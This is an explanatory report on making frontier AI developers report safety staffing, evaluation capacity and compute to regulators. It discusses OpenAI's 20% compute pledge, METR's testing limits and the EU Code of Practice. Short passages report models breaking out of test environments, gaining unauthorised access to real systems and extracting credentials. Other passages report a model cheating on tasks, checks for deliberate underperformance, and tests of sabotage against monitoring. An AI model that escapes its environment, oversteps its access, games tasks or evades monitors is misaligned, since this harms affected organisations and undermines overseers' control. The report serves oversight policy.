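# Requiring AI developers to report safety staffing, evaluation capacity and compute to regulators

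## What a safety-resource report is and why a regulator would want one

In a safety-resource report, an AI developer tells a regulator what staff, computing power and testing capacity it has for safety work, what it needs, and where it falls short. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing power ("compute") used to train a model, and sometimes by revenue as well. Many of these companies already publish safety policies and test results. A resource report adds information about whether a company has the means to do the testing and monitoring it has promised.

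### What developers do before a release

Before a frontier developer releases a model, its staff test what harm the model could help cause. These dangerous-capability tests cover fields such as biological weapons and hacking. In one common hacking test, called a "capture-the-flag" challenge, testers place secret information on a machine in a simulated network and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, started with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added other tests. It runs these tests without its usual misuse filters because the aim is to measure what the underlying model can do.

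Developers test the safeguards separately. Testers try to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it. They can also instruct a model to sabotage its own work and count how often the company's monitoring catches the sabotage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this measure for developers that use their own models in research. Monitoring has to continue after release, and it also has to cover the models used inside the company, where they now write much of the code.

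Some developers also have an external evaluator test their models. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that specialises in this work, examined OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating on tasks but helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. After testing, the developer's managers decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

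### What evaluation capacity consists of

Safety resources are the staff, compute, money, time and tools that a developer assigns to finding and reducing the risks of its models. Evaluation capacity, a narrower idea, is how much competent safety testing the developer can complete in a given time. It depends on staff, compute, calendar time, secure places to run the tests, and tests hard enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

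METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) at which a model succeeds half the time. To measure it, staff first get access to the new model, try it on a small set of tasks, and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Those runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process therefore takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Doubling the compute would save half a day at most. METR also warns that its limited capacity leads it to skip some releases. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a measurement included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

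Tests also need replacing, because once models pass nearly everything in a set, their scores no longer measure how capable they are. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed human experts on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. It acknowledged that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. In a March note, METR (2026) put the longest task at under 30 hours and said the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Chan and colleagues report the same problem at Anthropic, where Claude Opus 4.6 had exhausted all of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations.

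METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. These tasks relieve the shortage of early 2026, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents the new results, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. New tests must be written by people who are in short supply, and where METR wants a human baseline, skilled professionals must also take them. METR's evidence suggests that models cannot yet write the tests. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

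A test environment can fail even when the people, the compute and the tests are all in place. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The cause was a misunderstanding about internet access between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no access, but the machines were online. In the most serious incident, the model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

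Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. It had the same testers, chips and challenges as the day before, but its capacity to test for hacking had fallen to zero.

A resource report would not necessarily have prevented this. The earliest incident was in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the faulty configuration until July, so an honest report filed in May would have described the environment as sound. But it might have exposed thin preparation. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the test logs would have revealed the fault sooner. That work takes staff time, and some of the staff work for contractors, so a report limited to the developer's own payroll would omit them.

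### Shortfalls

A shortfall is the amount by which the resources required for a stated safety task exceed those available:

shortfall = required − available

where the answer is zero if the developer has enough. The calculation has to run separately for each resource, because a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another.

Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators and one secure test environment, and each new model needs 40 person-weeks of work and six weeks in the environment. Over a 13-week quarter, the developer has 260 person-weeks and 13 environment-weeks available. Two releases would take 80 person-weeks and 12 environment-weeks, so it could test both. Four would take 160 person-weeks and 24 environment-weeks, leaving it 11 environment-weeks short. It could then finish testing only two of the four models, and hiring more evaluators wouldn't change that. A regulator who received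 only headcount, budget and equipment figures could not tell which situation the developer was in, because those figures are the same in both.

The regulator needs to see the release schedule and what each release requires, alongside the numbers. It can then ask for a remediation plan, which is a dated commitment to close the shortfall, with interim restrictions (here, holding back two models) until the developer has closed it.

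Setting the requirement is harder than counting what is available. Chan and colleagues use a measure similar to the shortfall, the "oversight gap", which is the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. They track changes in the need rather than its absolute level, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently. A developer that writes its own requirement may also be tempted to set it low, which would eliminate the shortfall on paper. To address this, the developer could state the requirement with reasons and the regulator could dispute it. That would fit the assumption in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves.

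The safety resources a developer needs also change over time. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez argues that when each model arrives sooner, there is less time to verify it before it helps build its successor. A testing team that was large enough one year could therefore be too small the next, even if nobody left.

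Safety compute is also hard to define. It is computing power used for safety research, safety testing and monitoring, but the term means little until a developer states what it counts. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety work or product development. Developers already track their compute closely to control costs, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the raw data probably exist, but it is difficult to sort them into categories that mean the same thing at two companies.

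### How resource reports differ from other safety reports

Regulators can ask developers for several kinds of safety information, and each leaves something out.

| Kind of report | Content | What a regulator cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Tests and precautions the developer has promised | Whether the developer has the means to carry them out |
| Test results | How a model performed | Whether testers ran out of time or of hard enough tests |
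| Incident report | A failure or near miss that has occurred | Where the next failure is likely |
| Resource report | Staff, compute, time, environments and tests, set against a requirement | How well the developer uses them |

Proposals for AI reporting have mostly concerned the first three. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could disclose about their models, the risks and the safeguards, but barely covers safety resources. Its closest coverage is an appendix on biological risks, which includes the size of the testing team, the types of people on it and their skills. Those details help a regulator interpret a result, because "no dangerous capability found" is weaker evidence from two generalists than from a dozen virologists.

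A duty to report to a regulator also differs from a duty to publish. Published compute figures would show competitors how a company divides its effort, and a published list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send details of model development to government alone, and share information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals.

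Confidentiality makes it harder for the public to check an outside review, as METR's review of Anthropic shows. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers of the public version therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR also needed Anthropic's invitation to do the review. A regulator with a legal right to the information wouldn't need one, though the public would still have to rely on the regulator.

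### The argument over a duty to report

The case for a legal duty to report rests on developers knowing about gaps in their safety work before outsiders do. A developer's staff know that they skipped a test, or that one environment has to serve four releases, months before an accident could reveal it. Outsiders may never find out, because a model that went through only half its tests can behave well for a long time. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited access to information.

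Competition discourages companies from voluntarily disclosing safety shortfalls. A company that admits it is short of testers gives its rivals a selling point and may give a future plaintiff evidence. Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage, legal liability and the fear that competitors will stay silent among the main obstacles to reporting of any kind. Requiring every frontier developer to report would remove the fear about competitors, and keeping the reports confidential would reduce reputational damage. Liability would need separate treatment, and Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

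The main objection is that resources don't guarantee results. A company with 200 safety staff can ignore what they find, and Chan and colleagues similarly note that organisations with the capacity for oversight may forgo it because of cost or negligence. Headcount is an especially poor guide when AI tools are changing how much one person can do. A fall in the number of testers might mean that the company is testing less carefully or that it has automated the tedious part of the job. The figures are still useful, since a developer with no working test environment cannot test, but they are much stronger evidence of a lack of capacity than of good practice.

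The objection is stronger when a penalty depends on the reported number. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A company told to show more safety staff and compute can retitle engineers who work mostly on products and reclassify ordinary training runs as safety work. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude, and Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility that requiring developers to disclose test results would discourage some from testing rigorously. A company can also avoid reporting a shortfall by never working out what it needs.

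Regulators have two standard defences against inaccurate reports. They can require an attestation, a formal statement that the report is accurate, from a named officer or independent auditor who can be held to it. They can also compare the report with administrative records, which the company keeps for other purposes, such as payroll or the job logs of its computing clusters. Both work better for checking what resources are available than what resources are required, because administrative records don't show what is required. Armed forces, nursing homes, listed companies and defence suppliers have all had to report on their own capacity or weaknesses under similar pressures. The AI industry has one early case in OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety.

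## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment research team. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend, and the new team was to work on aligning systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

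The plan depended on compute. The team would first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on alignment. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected them.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. At the top, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and further down it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It also expected many teams to contribute, and said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

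### Refused requests and the end of the team

OpenAI divides its compute among teams in a budget that it reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can ask for extra chips, which the company calls "flex" compute. For his Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

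The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

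Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, a little over ten months into its planned four years. OpenAI told Axios that it was redistributing the work across the company (*OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

*OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on how much compute the team actually received. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that its share was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and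 Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people on one side of a dispute. Some of Kahn's sources may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the two articles can't be counted as having ten independent sources. Leike made the complaint under his own name but gave no figure. Still, the accounts agree that the team's share was far below 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

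### What OpenAI later said it had promised

On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety (US Senate letter, 2024). If so, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the percentage it was actually dedicating only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a figure.

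Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes, saying the company had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, rather than for one team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) shortened this to 20% of the company's computing resources. Altman's version, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, also left out the word "secured".

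| Version | Share of what | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

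Kwon had a point about the team, since the 2023 announcement mentions contributions from many teams. A share of 1% or 2% for Superalignment alone would therefore not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But he also widened the purpose to "AI safety". OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment and had described the safety of ChatGPT as existing work. Under the wider purpose, the company could count computing it would have done anyway, such as testing its next product for misuse.

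### How much 20% could have been

OpenAI did not explain how to convert the chips a company secures into the chip-hours a research team uses. It might have meant that the team could run a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 for all four years, or that the team would get a fixed amount of computing to use over the period. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

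The gap between these readings becomes much larger as a developer's compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, a developer has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples every year. The percentages below are shares of each year's total.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
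| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, safety would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. The senators' question is most naturally read in the generous way, but OpenAI never promised that. If OpenAI meant only 20% of the compute it had in July 2023, safety would get less than 1% of the total by the fourth year, however the company scheduled it.

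If the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is right, OpenAI broke the pledge on most of these readings. The team existed only in the first year, when an even spread would have given it 5%. But the figure is consistent with a schedule that leaves nearly all the compute to the end, which would give OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver. That defence is hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI refused extra chips to the team it had called its "chief basic research bet".

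The age of the chips matters too. A company might have 50 old chips and 50 new ones that are each three times as fast. If it gave its safety team 20 of the old ones, the team would have 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power.

OpenAI could have prevented most of this confusion by promising a specific number of chip-hours on a named type of chip, and by stating how much was due each quarter and what work counted. It could also have published how often it refused the team's requests. A refused request is close to direct evidence of a shortfall, because it shows the gap between what a team said it needed and what it received.

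But refusals of compute need to be compared with how other teams fared, since every team at a fast-growing company wants more chips. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes OpenAI researchers applying to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to validate their work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said such research received most of the company's compute. Without a definition of "long-term research", outsiders can't test his claim any better than the 20% promise.

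Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to check the pledge. The senators could only ask about it, and Kahn had to rely on people who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they spoke openly. The company's computing logs might have shown whether it kept the pledge.

### Later disclosures about compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic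 called these figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

These figures are more useful than OpenAI's pledge because Anthropic named a denominator, research compute, and gave a rule for work with two purposes. But they describe a single week. If safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that adds another 100, the safety share falls to 3% even though nobody has cut safety work. The figures also don't show safety's share of Anthropic's total compute, because they leave out the chips that serve customers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveats that some safety research needs people more than chips and that the industry has no standard method of measurement.

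Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* soon reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". The figure was actually a share of research compute, and it covered safety work in general. By July 2026, coverage of OpenAI's pledge had also dropped the original denominator, with The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describing it as "20% of the company's compute".

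OpenAI has since published a 20% figure for monitoring, which is easy to confuse with its earlier promise. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would take about 2% of the total.

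This second 20% may be more useful to a regulator, because it helps establish how much compute a safety task requires. A developer that plans 1,000 units of monitored inference needs about 200 more for the monitoring. If it has only 150 to spare, it has to find more chips or run its models less. However, OpenAI warned that this overhead varies substantially between workloads. Monitoring would also count towards the 2023 pledge under Kwon's broad definition, even though it differs from research on aligning superintelligence.

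In the same post, OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had previously missed some training and inference with tools. A significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next model, remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was monitoring its frontier models across "most" deployment settings, including every internal one that uses tools. This suggests that coverage had grown, but it doesn't show how much was still missing or when OpenAI expected to finish.

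Outsiders are trying to supply the missing totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research organisation estimates the compute that five large developers use for research and inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload and publish how they divide their compute. In one of its two example disclosures, capabilities research takes 66% of the total. In the other, which represents a deliberate slowdown, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Publishing a safety figure in that format would at least let readers compare it with the company's other uses of compute.

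### Staff and testing time

Information about safety staff has come mostly from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, but only about 16 remained by August. His count is good evidence that people were leaving but weaker evidence of how much safety work OpenAI could still do, because he was counting from outside and the company had moved the Superalignment staff to other teams.

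Reorganisations make such counts even harder to interpret. The Next Web lists two more safety teams that OpenAI closed after Superalignment: AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. The Financial Times then reported that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. Moving specialists closer to the engineers may improve their work or leave them less able to delay a launch. To know whether testing had shrunk, a regulator would need the hours staff spent on each kind of test before and after the change.

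The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. That same month, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was acceptable for safety standards to delay a release, according to Axios. The reports are a reason to doubt that OpenAI followed this principle, but they also can't show whether testers dropped an important test or just worked long hours. Finding out would require a list of the tests OpenAI had planned and the ones it finished.

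A developer can also reveal a shortage without calling it one, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 Risk Report. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automated research because the model could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. The survey does not show how many people or how much time it would take to build harder tests.

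According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. None of the four claims they will examine concerns staffing or compute.

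Apollo may still hear about shortages from the employees it talks to. Under the agreement, it can publish what it learns in those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test for lack of chips, and Apollo found no other evidence, OpenAI could keep the detail out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

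## The European Union's Code of Practice and its reports on evaluation resources

The European Union already has a limited form of resource report. Developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to tell the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, what access and resources their testers had for each model they release. Under the Code, they do not have to report what the testers needed but did not get.

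### From the AI Act to the Model Report

The legal basis is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through products that use the models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute passes a threshold. According to Mondaq's *Another EU AI Act Milestone*, providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

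The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission presented on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet those duties and sets out ten commitments on safety and security. A provider that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although adherence isn't conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign can show compliance by other appropriate means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It must still meet Article 55, but it hasn't agreed to send the Code's reports, so the AI Office may have to ask it for information that signatories send routinely.

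Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its general approach to assessing and reducing systemic risk. Before it places a model on the market, it also writes a Model Report, which gives the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need its own report, even if it writes much of the company's code.

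The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to cover the reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape, but not the testers' resources, so the AI Office could find out three weeks after a launch that the testers had been rushed. The public may never find out, because signatories publish only a summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave resources out.

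### What testers must receive

Measure 7.3(1)(g) of the Code requires the Model Report to describe "the access and other resources provided" to the company's own evaluation teams and to independent external evaluators. The company can instead arrange for the external evaluators to send their part directly to the AI Office. An evaluator who had to rush has less reason to hide it than the company that set the deadline, but may still play it down if they hope to be invited back.

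Appendix 3.4 specifies what the company's own teams must have, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same resources to external evaluators.

| Resource | What the company must provide | Figure or example in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk | A relevant PhD, a published test method or three years' experience |
| Model access | Adequate access, including internal data where appropriate | A version with the fewest safeguards |
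| Information | Model specifications, training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) |
| Time | Enough to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Compute | An adequate budget | Long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but no amount |
| Staff | Adequate staffing | None |
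| Engineering | An adequate budget and support | Fixing bugs and refusals that would lower a score |

External evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The company may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff.

The only figure for the amount of any resource is the 20 business days, which Samwald and colleagues offer as an example. A company could allow ten days and argue that a familiar test needed no more. There is no example figure for compute or staffing. Companies can also choose their own units in the Model Report. One might give chip-hours on a named chip and another a sum of money, and the AI Office would find it hard to compare the reports.

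The drafters did quantify effort elsewhere in the Code. They define the outside attackers that a company's security should consider as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A similar definition of likely misusers could have helped with dangerous-capability tests, because signatories agree to match the effort those misusers would put into drawing out a model's abilities. If the misusers were defined as ten people working for several months, three testers working for four weeks would look insufficient.

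Commitment 8 is broader than the appendices because it covers everyone responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing resources, and access to information and knowledge, in amounts appropriate to the risk. This is close to the full list of safety resources. Signatories' Frameworks describe who is responsible for managing risk, but they don't have to state how much of these resources those people receive.

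A company can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility by adopting a standard structure in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management can't also run a business activity that creates the risk, such as research or product development. A company that puts safety and research under one executive, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would need to give the monitoring role to someone else or justify a different arrangement. The separation gives safety staff an executive to argue for their budget, and the Superalignment team had no such executive after Sutskever left.

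### Why a shortfall can stay out of the report

Suppose an evaluation team asks for 30 business days and 40,000 chip-hours to test a new model, and its managers approve 20 days and 15,000 chip-hours. The company can fulfil Measure 7.3(1)(g) by reporting only the approved amounts in its Model Report. The AI Office would then see a team with the recommended four weeks and a respectable computing budget. The company doesn't have to mention the original request, even though refused requests were among the best evidence of a shortage at OpenAI.

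A signatory might reply that the requirement for "adequate" resources already covers the shortfall. If the team needed 40,000 chip-hours, then 15,000 was inadequate and the company has broken its commitment. The AI Office can dispute the company's judgement. But a company then can't admit a shortfall without admitting a breach, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever it provided was adequate. A team that knows this may stop putting its requests in writing.

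A shortage could still show up indirectly. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for the limits of their tests, and the Model Report gives details of that margin. A company whose testers ran out of time should therefore widen the margin. The AI Office would learn of the problem if the company said it had done so because the tests were incomplete. But the company could instead attribute the uncertainty to the difficulty of the science, which would often be partly true.

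The Code's closest equivalent to shortfall reporting is the Framework assessment under Measure 1.3. A signatory reviews its adherence to its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is failing. It records any failures and the reasons for them, and writes a remediation plan if it might fail again. Suppose a company promised to run a test at a certain point in training but skipped it because its only secure environment was busy. The company would have to record the missed test and the reason, and write a plan to fix the problem if it could recur.

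That review depends on what the company promised. The Framework needs only a high-level description of the company's processes, and a company can assign too few people to a vaguely worded task and still follow its Framework. The AI Office also may not see the review. Signatories agree to send the AI Office the Framework and any updates, but the Code doesn't list the review among the documents they must send. They do agree to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can give the AI Office evidence on request.

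Model Reports also tend not to show shortages that build up across several releases. The hypothetical developer in the first section had one secure environment and four models to test in a quarter, with time for only two. It could accurately describe that same environment in four separate Model Reports. Signatories may combine models in one report only if the risk work on one makes no sense without the other.

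The AI Office does receive some information about the future that would help it spot the problem. In their Frameworks, signatories estimate when they will have models that exceed their current highest level of risk. In each Model Report, they outline how they expect to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards they plan to add. They don't have to say how many testers or environments this work will need, so the AI Office would have to estimate the demand itself.

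### Smaller firms, similar models and missing evaluators

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", can reduce the detail in their Model Reports to reflect their size and capacity. They can also ask the AI Office for support or resources in arranging external evaluations. Reducing the detail makes sense for a company with no compliance department, but it means regulators learn less about the companies most likely to be short of evaluation resources. A start-up with three evaluators and a highly capable model could send the AI Office a less detailed account of its testing than a company with 200 evaluators.

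A different exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company chooses a reference model that was on the market before the Code's publication, or that has been through the full assessment. It must know that model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if:

- it creates no materially different risk scenario;
- it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
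- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The company then does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly update of the Model Report. It still has to describe the resources of its own testers.

Benchmarks that no longer separate models could undermine this exemption by making a more capable model look no better than its predecessor. The exemption requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should rule these out. An earlier draft explicitly excluded them, but the final definition of "state-of-the-art" omits the exclusion. A developer with few hard tests might therefore qualify more easily for the exemption than one with many.

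A company can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions, which means telling the regulator that a testing resource was missing. The rule doesn't cover a shortage of chips or of the company's own staff. The company also sets the terms of its search, so it could deter good evaluators by offering too little time or access. The AI Office would need to see the offer to know whether evaluators were unavailable.

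### The targets that the drafters dropped

The drafters had considered much more specific rules. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which a European Commission timeline dates to 19 December 2024, included possible targets for "elicitation". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. For the most serious risks, the engineering hours spent on elicitation would average 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. The target for lesser risks was 33%. Another possible target reserved 10% of research hours for exploratory safety research, with an exemption for smaller companies and those that release only open-source models.

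Like OpenAI's 20% pledge, these targets were unclear about what total the percentage applied to. Suppose the largest non-safety project takes 20,000 engineering hours, including 4,000 on elicitation. A target of 75% would give safety testers 15,000 hours if it applied to the whole project, but 3,000 if it applied only to elicitation. The accompanying text suggests the smaller figure, but the wording of the target allows either.

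The drafters also proposed that companies have their evaluators ready, and their tests designed and tried out, before a final training run. A developer that checked this would probably discover a shortage months before release, when it could still hire people or build another environment. The final Code omits both the readiness commitment and the numerical targets.

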